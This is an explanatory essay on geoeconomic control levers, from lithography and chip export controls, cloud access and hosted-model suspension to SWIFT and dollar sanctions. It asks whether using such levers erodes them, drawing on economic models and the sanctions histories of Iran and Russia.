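# Whether using a control lever over AI weakens it for later use

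## What counts as a control lever over AI, and what would its erosion look like?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all users until July 1.

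The department was using a control lever, which is a power to deny, suspend or shut down something that others depend on. The government or company that holds this power is the controller, and the party the controller uses it against is the target. Bystanders are everyone else who sees the lever used and may start preparing in case it is used against them. Both groups then have a reason to look for a workaround, such as a substitute, a stockpile, a smuggling route or a new supplier. If enough of them find one, a government that used its lever over a small matter may find it weak in an emergency. Levers also weaken for reasons unrelated to their use, and the subject is difficult mainly because it is hard to tell whether use or something else weakened a lever.

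### The levers, from the bottom of the supply chain up

AI models run on chips, many of them in rented data centers, and the chips come from factories full of specialized machines. A controller can interrupt this supply chain at several stages, some of which have far fewer suppliers than others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of the suppliers' market shares and gives a monopoly a score of 10,000. US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, score about 10,000. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip, scores 8,100. Cloud computing scores 1,410, and the use of leading models scores about 1,150.

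The Dutch company ASML holds the lithography monopoly because it is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which Chinese factories rely on. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon are leading suppliers too, so Washington shares this lever with The Hague and Tokyo. The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would tighten export controls by having US officials press allies to require licenses for exporting equipment to listed Chinese plants and for servicing it there, and to refuse those licenses as a matter of policy. Allies would have 150 days to comply. After that, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US jurisdiction to foreign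 goods made with US software, technology or components.

Equipment controls act slowly, because a factory that cannot buy new machines keeps making chips with its old ones. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), a Dutch news report that draws on POLITICO. Withholding maintenance, which is harder to stockpile, would work faster but still take about a year. IO+ reports that without ASML's technicians, the factories' yields (the proportion of chips that work) would degrade within 12 to 18 months.

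Chips are the next stage. One firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large models, according to market estimates that Akimitsu collected. The US government controls their export through licenses. Refusing a license stops the next shipment at once, but chips already in a foreign data center keep working without anyone's consent. The refusal does more harm as the owner's needs outgrow its stock. Akimitsu notes that the computing power used to train a model has doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era. If that pace holds, a stock of chips just large enough to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) today would supply a quarter of the computing power needed to train one a year from now.

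Renting out computing power gives the controller more continuous control than selling chips does, because the provider can cut off access. Three companies hold 63 percent of the cloud market. Governments can control customers' access through the cloud operators, and the US government extended this control in November 2026, when the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule to keep buyers from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips going into data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Neither cutting off access nor the rule recovers a model that a customer has already trained and copied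 out, and the rule doesn't cover data centers that contain no US technology.

Access to a hosted model is the quickest lever, because customers never possess the model and only have the right to send requests to a computer that runs it. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in June, and Fable 5 was unavailable within hours. But the lever works only on the developer's own servers. It doesn't affect competitors' products or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without further permission. Akimitsu found that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the largest provider had 19 percent of use in July 2026 and Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent. OpenRouter is only one platform, but these figures suggest that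 alternatives can be easy to find.

Unlike all of these, an order to shut a system down binds the operator, so everybody loses the system, including the controller's own citizens. The June directive was formally a narrower measure, an export control on access by foreigners, and it became a shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A shutdown order takes effect as soon as the operator obeys. However, the operator must be within the controller's jurisdiction, and any copies of the model that other people hold keep running.

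Levers further up the chain act faster, but the things they control have closer substitutes. A developer can switch models in an afternoon, while nobody has yet built an equivalent of ASML. This fits the political scientist Drezner's broader observation, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, that technologies with massive fixed costs are generally less vulnerable to disruption.

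### What passes through a hub, and who can see it

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, gives the standard account of where this kind of power comes from. Businesses like to connect to whatever everyone else already uses, so global networks tend to develop a few large hubs. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it or penalize them for using it (the chokepoint effect). It can also collect the information that flows through the hub (the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where one watcher can observe everyone).

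Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs both legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to exploit it. A state can have jurisdiction without the institutions it needs, and their example is the internet. American agencies collected vast amounts of foreign data from US technology and telecommunications companies, which a former director of the National Security Agency called "a home game for us." But the government had no institutions that could oblige those companies to cut other countries off. Some markets have no hub at all, such as oil, which has so many sellers that no single point controls it.

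The company that hosts an AI model can see the most of what its users do. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* justified this as a way to study and block jailbreaks, meaning tricks that get a model past its safeguards. A cloud operator sees less of what its customers do, and a chip seller may see little beyond an order and a shipping address. When a user leaves a hosted model for a downloaded one, the developer therefore loses both the power to refuse that user and any chance of noticing what the user is doing. Similarly, a government that drives chip buyers to smugglers no longer knows how many chips they have, which matters a good deal if it ever wants to negotiate limits on those chips.

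### Reach, and four ways to lose it

A lever's strength is its reach, meaning whom it can still affect and how much they would lose by going without what it controls. Prices are a poor guide to that loss. Akimitsu shows this with a standard result from economics. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. An input that makes up one percent of a chip's cost could therefore double in price and the chip would cost only about one percent more, but without the input the chip could not be made at all. A cheap input can thus give a lever enormous reach, as long as nobody has a replacement.

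The most obvious way for reach to shrink is substitution, where the target buys from another supplier or learns to make the product itself. That supplier can be in an allied country. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that in June 2025 the US official Jeffrey Kessler complained to Congress that other countries were undermining American controls by "backfilling." A stockpile can also serve as a substitute until it runs out or breaks down.

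Evasion differs from substitution because the evader still wants the controller's product and gets it secretly. *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026) reports that American officials confronted ASML in June 2026 over the possibility that an EUV machine had reached China in violation of the restrictions. Even if one did, its owner would presumably still want ASML's parts and technicians. Because an evader remains partly dependent on the controller, evasion usually reduces the controller's reach less than a working substitute would.

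Sometimes the target is as exposed as ever, but courts, legislatures, allies or domestic industries can prevent the controller from acting. The Dutch government called the MATCH Act's claim to jurisdiction over ASML "unacceptable," IO+ reports. Its reasons were commercial as well as constitutional, since ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban would cost the company 14 to 15 percent of its revenue. If the Dutch hold out and Washington declines to force them, the lever will no longer work on Chinese factories, even though they will need ASML's technicians as much as before.

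The last of the four is credibility, which depends on two beliefs. People must believe that the controller would carry out a threat, or the threat will not influence them. They must also believe the controller's assurance that it will leave alone anyone who meets stated conditions. If they do not, they cannot count on good behavior to keep them safe, and a prudent bystander will start work on a workaround whatever it thinks of the controller's aims. In the case of the June directive, for example, Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, so a foreign customer could not know what conduct, if any, would have kept the service on.

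### Holding, threatening and using

A controller can simply hold a lever, threaten to use it, or use it, and people may respond to any of these. The government still held a lever after the Commerce Department lifted its June order. Fortune (2026) described a remaining risk to Anthropic's plans to go public, which was that the government could turn off the company's models whenever it liked. The MATCH Act, still a bill in November 2026, is an example of a threat.

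Farrell and Newman expect countermeasures from states that have been targeted and from states that fear they will be. This makes it hard to tell whether a real countermeasure was caused by the use of a lever. CXMT and YMTC, for example, may have stockpiled DUV machines because the Netherlands had already used its lever in 2023 by restricting some DUV exports, because they expected tighter restrictions, or because they were expanding and wanted more machines. Only the machines they would not have bought without the 2023 restrictions are a consequence of use.

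### Loss compared with what?

Decay without use is the reach a lever would lose even if nobody used it, as rivals catch up and technology spreads. Erosion through use is the additional loss caused by using the lever. It equals R₀ − R₁, where R₀ is the reach the lever would have today if nobody had used it, and R₁ is the reach it actually has. Researchers can try to measure R₁, but they cannot observe R₀.

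A fall in a country's market share after it uses a lever doesn't show how much of the fall the use caused. Suppose a country sells 90 percent of the world's supply of some laser part. It refuses to sell to a neighbor for six months, and five years later its share is 60 percent. If the neighbor had begun building its own laser factory two years before the refusal, and the factory was always going to take 25 points, then the refusal caused only 5 points of the 30-point fall. Now suppose the refusal also deprived the factory of tools it needed and set it back, and that the seller's share would otherwise have dropped to 55 percent. In that case, using the lever preserved 5 points, at least for a while.

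Market share is also only a proxy for reach. The seller could have kept its 90 percent while every customer tested a second supplier and stockpiled its product, and its next refusal would have hurt none of them. Real figures can mislead in the same way. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China provided 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025 and that the company expected about 20 percent in 2026, though its chief executive described Chinese demand as strong. Those percentages measure ASML's dependence on China, so they don't show how well China could manage without ASML.

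R₀ can't be observed, so the evidence for it has to be indirect. A program that had a budget and a site before the lever was used is mostly decay, while a sudden increase in its funding afterward may be erosion. It also helps to look at similar goods that nobody restricted, and at whether bystanders changed their plans. Forecasts by interested parties are weaker evidence. In Zhang's report, Dassen said the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. That claim has the right form because it compares two futures, but he has sales to protect and the Chinese effort was already under way. Timing can also rule erosion out. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* noted that when the June order ended, a Chinese model had just matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests. The order had lasted eighteen days and can hardly have had much effect on a model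 that was already finished.

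## Why would using a lever weaken it?

Using a lever can erode it only if somebody responds by paying for a workaround. Suppose that a country would lose L if a controller cut it off, that it puts the chance of a cut-off at p, and that an alternative good enough to prevent the loss would cost F to build. If the country cares only about its average result, it builds when

pL > F.

Suppose the possible loss, L, is 100 and building a way to avoid it costs F, or 5. If the probability of the loss, p, is 1 percent, the expected loss is 1, so building isn't worthwhile. If p is 10 percent, the expected loss is 10, so it is. Building breaks even when p equals F divided by L, or 5 percent.

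A use raises p for the target, which now knows that the controller will act against it. It also raises p for bystanders, who learn that the controller has the legal authority, the cooperation of its companies and the will to carry out a cut-off. If their estimate rises from 1 to 10 percent, every bystander with these numbers starts building, including allies that the controller never thought of cutting off, but none of them do if it rises only to 3 percent. The damage therefore depends on how many dependents a use pushes past their break-even points, which vary widely. A country that would lose 300 builds once p exceeds 1.7 percent, while one whose alternative would save it only 40 of the 100, perhaps because its homemade chips are slow, waits until p passes 12.5 percent.

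When private companies make this calculation, they count only their own losses. A bank that drops its backup payment provider to save money does not count what its customers' suppliers would lose if payments stopped. This gives governments a reason to introduce subsidies, purchasing rules or bans on the foreign product. Such measures, taken in advance to make a country less vulnerable to a cut-off, are called anti-coercion policy.

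### Why the alternative outlasts the scare

If the controller restores access, everybody calms down, and p returns to 1 percent, no country would start building an alternative. But a country that has already built one cannot get its 5 back, so it only has to decide whether the alternative is worth its upkeep. If upkeep costs 0.5, the country keeps the alternative because it still prevents an expected loss of 1, so a brief scare can permanently reduce the lever's reach.

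This depends on most of the cost being sunk. If upkeep were 3 instead of 0.5, the country would scrap its alternative as soon as p fell below 3 percent. A tested model stored on a server costs very little to keep, but a chip factory that sells at a loss needs a subsidy every year, and a finance ministry will eventually question it.

Early builders can also lower F for those who come later by training engineers, finding the mistakes and publishing designs. If F drops from 5 to 2, countries that put p at 3 percent start building too, even though they have seen no further use of the lever. With software, F can fall almost to zero. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that in the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic publications and open-source code, and by 2000 the government had largely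 dismantled the controls under pressure from industry. This is weak evidence of erosion through use, since cryptographers had their own reasons to publish, but it does show how low F can be for the next user once somebody has released working software. *Sovereign by necessity* describes the same problem with open-weight AI models. If F is 0.5, even a 1 percent chance of losing 100 justifies keeping a copy. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) raises the possibility that limits on computing hardware and uncertain access to proprietary models have made locally run models more valuable.

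Departures can also make the controlled system worse. A payment network becomes less useful to each member when other members leave, and Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger describe in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) how one country's exit makes exit more attractive to the rest. In the rule, F includes the convenience a country gives up by moving to a smaller network, and that part of F shrinks as the big network loses members.

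### How scale economies create power and provoke resistance

The same three economists work this out formally in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026). They start from economies of scale, which also help to explain Farrell and Newman's large hubs. Rivals to a dominant payment system are poor substitutes simply because they have fewer users. The economists call a country that controls such a system a hegemon. Its power over others is the difference between what they earn with access to the system and what they would earn without it.

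The model has three stages. First, every government sets taxes and subsidies that steer its own firms toward or away from the hegemon's product. Next, the hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer, demanding money or some other concession in exchange for continued access. Finally, production takes place. Governments cannot change their taxes and subsidies after the hegemon makes its demands, because a country cannot build a financial system in the middle of a crisis.

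In an invented example, a country's banks would earn 100 with access to the American system. If they came to rely on it and then lost access, they would earn 40, because the home system would have too few users to work well. If their government had kept them off the American system from the start, the home system would have grown and they would earn 60. The hegemon can demand up to 60 from banks that depend on it, leaving them with as little as 40. A government that foresees this bans the American system so that its banks earn 60. Every other government reasons the same way, so no banks depend on the hegemon and it loses its power.

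In the model, all these countries end up worse off than if they had shared the system freely without a hegemon. Each government looks after its own security and ignores the benefit its banks bring to foreign users of the common network. Kranz (2026) reaches a similar result with a different argument in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*. In his two-country example, one country wants to make a certain share of its strategic goods at home. It reaches that target whether or not the two countries coordinate, but trade stops in at least half of the products when each sets its own tariffs and subsidies, while it continues in all of them under a coordinated agreement.

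Complete separation is an extreme result, as Clayton and colleagues acknowledge, and it follows from letting the hegemon take the entire gap. In their general model, governments still have an incentive to separate, but its strength depends on the industry. If there are no economies of scale or other spillovers, and prices do not respond, a government cannot improve its firms' fallback position by steering them, so it leaves them alone. The theory therefore applies best to industries like payment networks, and their plainer 2026 article adds information technology and AI.

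### Where American and Chinese power lies

Clayton and colleagues also estimate how much power the United States and China have. They calculate how far profits in a country would fall if it lost the inputs that a hegemon controls, after its firms had time to find the best substitutes. The table shows some of their results for 2019 in log points, which are close to percentages when the numbers are small. The allies include the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

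| Who withholds | From whom | Loss from goods and other services | Loss from finance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mexico | 10.0 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
| United States | Thailand | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| United States | China | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| United States and allies | China | 3.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| United States and allies | Singapore | 20.5 | 13.6 | 34.0 |
| China | Vietnam | 6.7 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
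| China | United States | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Finance makes up only about 5 percent of spending in the average country, but it accounts for half of American power over Thailand and more than a quarter of American power over Mexico. Nearly all of China's power comes from goods. American power over China also depends heavily on allies, because the United States alone could do China less harm than China could do to it.

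That last comparison depends on the method. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, simulated 3,160 complete breaks in trade between pairs of countries and compared the two sides' losses. They found the United States more powerful than all 79 of its partners, and China more powerful than all of its partners except the United States. They count lost customers as well as lost suppliers and give firms little time to adapt, whereas Clayton and colleagues count only lost supplies over the medium run. Both sets of figures describe whole economies, so they can miss a narrow chokepoint. Clayton and colleagues give the example of rare earths, which their broad category of goods may hide.

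### Why the first alternative does the most damage

A controller that supplies 95 percent of a good has much more power than one that supplies 80 percent, because the target has less to fall back on. Other suppliers provide 5 percent of the target's purchases in the first case and 20 percent, or four times as much, in the second.

The standard model of substitution in trade economics makes this exact. Suppose a country buys a good from several foreign suppliers whose versions are imperfect substitutes, and let σ measure how easily it can switch between them. If a controller with share ω of those purchases withdraws, the cost of getting the same benefit from the remaining suppliers rises by a factor of

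(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)).

When home production substitutes for imports with an elasticity of exactly 1 (meaning that the split of spending between the two stays fixed as prices change), the loss of profit is proportional to the logarithm of that factor, and so to

ln(1/(1 − ω)).

This expression equals 3.00 at a market share of 95 percent, 1.61 at 80 percent and 0.69 at 50 percent. A controller whose share falls from 95 to 80 percent therefore loses about 46 percent of its power, and one whose share falls from 95 to 50 percent loses about 77 percent.

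The logarithm is a special case of the formula that Clayton and colleagues use. They estimate the elasticity between home and foreign supplies at 0.89 for finance and 3 for goods. With those values and the average country's spending patterns, a fall in the controller's share of foreign supply from 95 to 80 percent removes about half of its power in finance and about a third in goods. A fall to 50 percent removes about 80 percent in finance and 67 percent in goods. The curve has the same general shape in both, but near-total control of imports gives less power to begin with where home products are decent substitutes.

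ω is also the controller's share of what the target buys abroad, which is not the same as its share of the world market. A second foreign supplier reduces ω and gets the full benefit of the curve. In the logarithmic case, making more at home reduces the controller's power only in proportion to the fall in imports. A country facing a near-monopolist may therefore gain more security from a modest foreign competitor than from a home industry of the same size, provided that the competitor would not join the cut-off.

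Russia is a rough example. On one reading of the data, the United States and its allies provided about 93 percent of Russia's imported financial services before 2014 and about 84 percent later. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved. Under the logarithmic formula, the change in share accounts for a fall of about 31 percent, and much of the rest comes from Russia's lower spending on foreign finance in general. But another data series shows the allied share almost unchanged, and Clayton and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

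A more basic reason for caution in applying the curve to AI is that it assumes a target small enough to turn to the remaining suppliers without driving up their prices. Thailand might manage that, but if China lost a supplier of 80 percent of its advanced chips, the suppliers of the other 20 percent could not suddenly make five times as many. For a large target, or for many small ones cut off together, an alternative supplier's spare capacity matters more than its market share.

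### What keeps dependents from leaving

Economies of scale also work in the controller's favor. A new payment system, for example, isn't very useful while it has few users, so it is hard to attract more. The controller can make this harder by keeping its own product cheap. Clayton and colleagues show that a hegemon may gain from subsidizing its exports, because low prices discourage other countries from developing their own industries.

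Controlling several levers also helps. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), an earlier part of the same research program, the hegemon's power comes from joint threats, such as suspending access to the dollar and to semiconductors together. A joint threat raises L, which strengthens the motive to prepare. But it can raise F even more, because a country that builds its own payment system still lacks chips.

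The dollar is the obvious example of a dominant system that has lasted. Weiss, in *Geopolitics and the U.S. Dollar's Future as a Reserve Currency*, concludes that a greater threat of sanctions is unlikely to reduce the dollar's share of official reserves drastically unless the economic incentives for holding dollars change. He notes that about three-quarters of foreign governments' holdings of safe US assets belong to countries with some military tie to the United States. Those governments may keep these assets because the alternatives are poor or because they think they are unlikely to be cut off, and the figure doesn't show which. A country can also keep its reserves in dollars while building a second way to make payments.

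Bystanders may also wait for someone else to pay for an alternative. Suppose ten countries each face an expected loss of 10 and could all share an alternative that costs 50. It would be worth 100 to the group, but no country would build it alone, and each has a reason to hope that the others will. Falling costs bring latecomers in, but they also give every country a reason to wait. Clayton and colleagues leave this problem out of their basic model, where each country's alternative works only at home. One very large target can solve the problem for everyone. If China's expected loss exceeds the cost of the alternative, China builds it, and smaller countries can buy the result.

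Finally, a successful use can deter other countries. The chance of a cut-off, p, is the chance that a country does something the controller objects to, multiplied by the chance that the controller then responds. Suppose each is 10 percent, so p is 1 percent. If a dramatic use convinces everybody that the controller will always respond, p rises to 10 percent. But a bystander that knows what the controller objects to can stop doing it. If that lowers the first chance to 1 percent, p returns to 1 percent and the bystander has no need to build anything.

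This kind of deterrence works only if the rule is clear and the bystander is willing to give up the conduct it forbids. If obeying costs more than F, the bystander builds instead. It may also refuse to obey on principle. In Kranz's model of coercion, a norm against yielding limits the concession that a rival can extract, so a country with such a norm needs less protection. The norm doesn't help against a controller that asks foreign users for no concession, as in the June order against Anthropic's models.

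### Is it the use or the expectation of it?

Officials tend to warn about overuse. In the Mercatus Center interview *Dan McDowell on Bucking the Buck*, the political scientist recalls a 2016 speech in which the US Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, warned that using sanctions more would encourage adversaries to look for ways around the dollar. Theoretical models suggest that the expectation of use can also weaken a lever. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, the hegemon never has to cut off a whole country. It threatens firms, which comply unless their governments have already pulled them out, and all the fragmentation comes from what governments expect. *International Sanctions and Dollar Dominance*, which models the dollar's role as a reserve currency, likewise finds that anticipation of sanctions alone can reduce the reserves that countries hold in dollars.

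Governments often threaten sanctions without imposing them. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) cites a dataset of 1,412 sanctions cases between 1945 and 2005, in which this happened 567 times (40 percent). Anyone who looked for workarounds only after sanctions were imposed would miss any that people built in response to threats alone.

Using a lever still does damage if it changes what people expect. Suppose bystanders think that a controller is either restrained, with a 1 percent chance of cutting them off over the relevant period, or aggressive, with a 20 percent chance. They are 95 percent sure that theirs is restrained, so they put p at about 2 percent, and with L at 100 and F at 5 they do not build. Then the controller cuts somebody off in circumstances like their own. An aggressive controller was twenty times as likely to do that, so they now think theirs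 is slightly more likely than not to be aggressive. Their estimate of p rises to about 11 percent, and they build.

If they had been certain from the start that the controller was aggressive, p would have been 20 percent and they would have built already. They would have learned nothing from the cut-off, so it would have caused no further erosion. If they had been certain that the controller was restrained, they would have treated the cut-off as a fluke and p would have stayed at 1 percent. Use does the most damage when people mostly trust the controller but are not sure about it. So a controller's first surprising use may reduce its reach more than its fifth, and counting uses is a poor way to measure erosion.

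It also means that never using a lever may not be enough to protect it. A controller can still drive its dependents away by repeatedly threatening to cut them off, or by hinting that it might in order to extract large concessions.

### What a controller gains by committing to restraint

In Clayton and colleagues' model, the hegemon can make a binding promise, before other governments set their policies, to take no more than a fixed fraction of what foreign firms earn with access. In the earlier example, suppose it promises to take at most 20 of the 100. The country's banks would then keep 80 by joining the American system, compared with 60 by staying out, so the government lets them join. The hegemon collects 20, but would have collected nothing without the promise. Clayton and colleagues prove that a small enough fraction always leaves the hegemon better off than no promise. The other countries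 gain as well. A promise to take nothing would bring the hegemon no revenue in this model, so it must still use some of its power to benefit from restraint.

This result is about the size of demands, while someone who wants to save a lever for emergencies cares about when it is used. The same logic applies through p, the perceived chance of a cut-off. With L at 100 and F at 5, an assurance that keeps p below 5 percent stops every such dependent from building. The controller can still use the lever in the rare case it reserved, but it gives up the freedom to use it for anything else.

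The model assumes that the hegemon will keep its word. Real controllers need something that deters them from breaking theirs, and Clayton and colleagues argue that the United States used institutions such as the World Trade Organization for this purpose after the Second World War. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) gives a similar account of those institutions, but observes that the current Trump administration appears to think they do not serve American interests well enough. Bystanders will discount an assurance if the next government could withdraw it, because an alternative may take years to build and last for decades.

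## What happened after countries were cut off from SWIFT and the dollar?

When a Turkish importer pays a Brazilian exporter in dollars, each company's bank uses a dollar account it holds at a bank in New York. The New York banks clear the payment by moving the money from one account to the other. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, only carries the message telling them to do so. A bank cut off from SWIFT can send its instructions another way, as long as other banks still keep accounts for it. That doesn't help if it loses dollar clearing, because it then has no account to send instructions about. In the Mercatus Center interview, McDowell says that 40 to 50 banks handle about 95 percent of the world's dollar payments through a clearing house called CHIPS. All of them must obey American law, which makes clearing the stronger lever.

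The US Treasury keeps a blacklist of people, companies and banks that the clearing banks may not serve. A foreign bank with no American branch could ignore the list, so the United States sometimes adds secondary sanctions, which threaten to blacklist the foreign bank if it deals with a target. The bank must then choose between a few Iranian or Russian customers and its access to dollars, and McDowell says banks almost always choose the dollars. He counts four countries under Treasury sanctions programs in 2000 and 21 in 2020. If each use seriously weakened the lever, the damage should be visible after twenty years of growing use.

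### Iran, with Europe and then against it

In March 2012 the European Union prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them on March 17. SWIFT's chief executive called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step." The campaign against Iran also targeted its oil sales and its central bank's reserves. Lew explained in a 2016 speech, *Remarks of Secretary Lew on the Evolution of Sanctions*, that an immediate ban on Iranian oil would have hurt China, Japan and South Korea and would probably have failed. Washington instead pressed buyers to cut their imports every six months for two years, and Iran's oil exports fell by 60 percent. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in 2015, and the next January SWIFT (2016) announced that the banks the European Union had taken off its list could reconnect.

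Europe had helped to impose that cut-off, so it had no reason to build a way around it. This changed in May 2018, when President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement over European objections and brought the sanctions back. Washington had no jurisdiction over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, but the threat of sanctions led SWIFT to suspend some Iranian banks again that November. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reported that the US government had told SWIFT it might face sanctions if it did not comply, while the European Union had tried to bar it from complying.

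The French finance minister, the German foreign minister and the president of the European Commission all called for more independence from the dollar. In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain created a company called INSTEX to keep trade with Iran going without the American payment system. A European company that owed money to Iran would instead pay a European company that Iran owed, so no money had to move between Europe and Iran. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Introducing a New Paper on 'Weaponized Interdependence'*, cited INSTEX as an example of the pushback a state invites when it overuses its control of a network's hubs.

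INSTEX completed one transaction, a delivery of medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. One reason is that it only gave companies a way to get paid. A German machine maker with American customers still risked being put on the blacklist for trading with Iran. INSTEX cost little compared with building a rival to the dollar, but companies that used it still faced most of the potential loss.

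The episode shows that European governments wanted to be less dependent after 2018 but could not easily manage it. That desire may not have lasted. McDowell thinks talk of a "more muscular" euro died down in 2022, when the Biden administration took care to act with Europe against Russia.

### Russia prepares, 2014 to 2021

In March 2014, after Russia seized Crimea and the United States imposed sanctions, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks. That summer Britain urged the European Union to consider removing Russia from SWIFT. The European Union decided against it, but Russia prepared in case it lost access to the card networks or SWIFT. Its central bank set up a national card operator in 2014, according to BTW Media. The bank began testing its own messaging system, SPFS, the same year, according to *Traffic of Russian SWIFT counterpart rises in 2022*. Russia then required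 Visa and Mastercard to process their domestic payments through the new operator, which also launched a Russian card brand, Mir. Russians had 493.9 million Mir cards by April 2026, or more than three per person.

The card operator is one of the clearest cases in the history of sanctions of a lever weakening through use, because it followed an actual suspension within months and addressed the weakness that the suspension had exposed. SPFS, by contrast, was a response to a cut-off that was only expected.

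SPFS stayed small for years. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that it had about 400 users, eight of them foreign, and that its daily traffic was about 15 percent of SWIFT's (presumably within Russia). Foreign banks had little reason to join while SWIFT still worked.

Russia's reserves followed a similar course. In 2014 officials talked of selling off their US Treasury securities but didn't, though the central bank did buy gold faster. McDowell dates the turning point to April 2018, when the Trump administration sanctioned 17 officials, seven oligarchs and a dozen large companies, including major exporters of metals and energy. The dollar's share of Russia's foreign currency reserves fell from about 45 percent at the start of that year to about 20 percent at the end. Over the same period, the share of Russian exports to China paid for in dollars fell from about 80 percent to about 30 percent.

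This is hard to explain as a decline that would have happened without sanctions, because a gradual trend would not have cut a country's dollar reserves by half in a single year. It also suggests that the severity of sanctions matters more than how many came before them. The United States had added sanctions on Russia in most years since 2014, but the large shift away from the dollar came only when it sanctioned companies at the center of the Russian economy.

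### The freeze of 2022

Most of the Russian trade that left the dollar in 2018 moved into euros, as did a good part of Russia's reserves. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union joined the United States in freezing the Russian central bank's assets, which left its euros as exposed as its dollars. The coalition froze nearly half of the bank's roughly $650 billion in currency and gold, according to FXStreet's *Fed Chair mum on foreign nations' evacuation of Gold from US* (2024). McDowell infers from the move into euros that Putin expected Europe not to join US sanctions.

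The rest of Russia's preparations held up better. It still had gold worth $130 billion to $140 billion, much of it in vaults on Russian soil, and McDowell estimates that another 16 or 17 percent of its reserves were in renminbi, which would be roughly $100 billion. Hard currency also kept coming in, because Europe needed Russian energy and the coalition designed its sanctions around that need. That income resulted from the coalition's choice not to use the lever fully, rather than from Russian workarounds.

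The European Union also ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks in March 2022, and more followed. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Not a Single russian Bank Has Been Able to Regain Access* (2025) reports that 93 institutions have been removed since the invasion and none has returned. By its figures, the number of SWIFT messages sent by Russian users fell 55.5 percent in 2022, to 70 million, and was down to 18 million in 2024. That implies about 157 million messages in 2021 and a fall of nearly nine-tenths by 2024. Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia is isolated. But the decline it reports is also a loss for the coalition, because the United States has had access to SWIFT data since an agreement after the September 11 attacks and can't read messages that Russian banks no longer send through SWIFT.

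The disconnection did little harm inside Russia. The central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, said that SPFS served banks throughout the country without interruption and that its traffic rose by about a quarter in 2022. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, but their existing cards kept working at Russian shops because the national operator was processing the payments.

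The same systems have struggled abroad. Foreign membership of SPFS jumped after the invasion, to more than 100 by September 2022, according to Rappler, but growth then slowed. Interfax (2025) reported 177 foreign participants from 24 countries at the end of 2024, and only 18 of those participants had joined that year. SWIFT has more than 11,000 users. The Bank of Russia describes SPFS as useful to institutions that already have correspondent relations, meaning that they keep accounts for each other. A safe way to send messages doesn't help a foreign bank that is afraid to hold a Russian bank's money. Several Turkish banks also stopped accepting Mir cards when the US Treasury warned in September 2022 that foreign banks risked sanctions if their dealings with Mir helped Russia evade the measures against it.

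### Can China's system do better?

CIPS, China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, is a more serious candidate than SPFS because it clears payments in renminbi as well as carrying payment messages. Fortune (2026), citing the political scientist Dongan Tan, reports that more than 4,900 banking institutions in 187 jurisdictions use it. That count shows how many institutions could use CIPS in an emergency, but not how much business has moved there. McDowell also doubts that CIPS can protect its users as it stands. *Bucking the Buck* (Niazi, 2024) summarizes his book of the same name as saying that China would first have to disconnect CIPS from the dollar and from existing communication and financial networks, which he thinks would be difficult.

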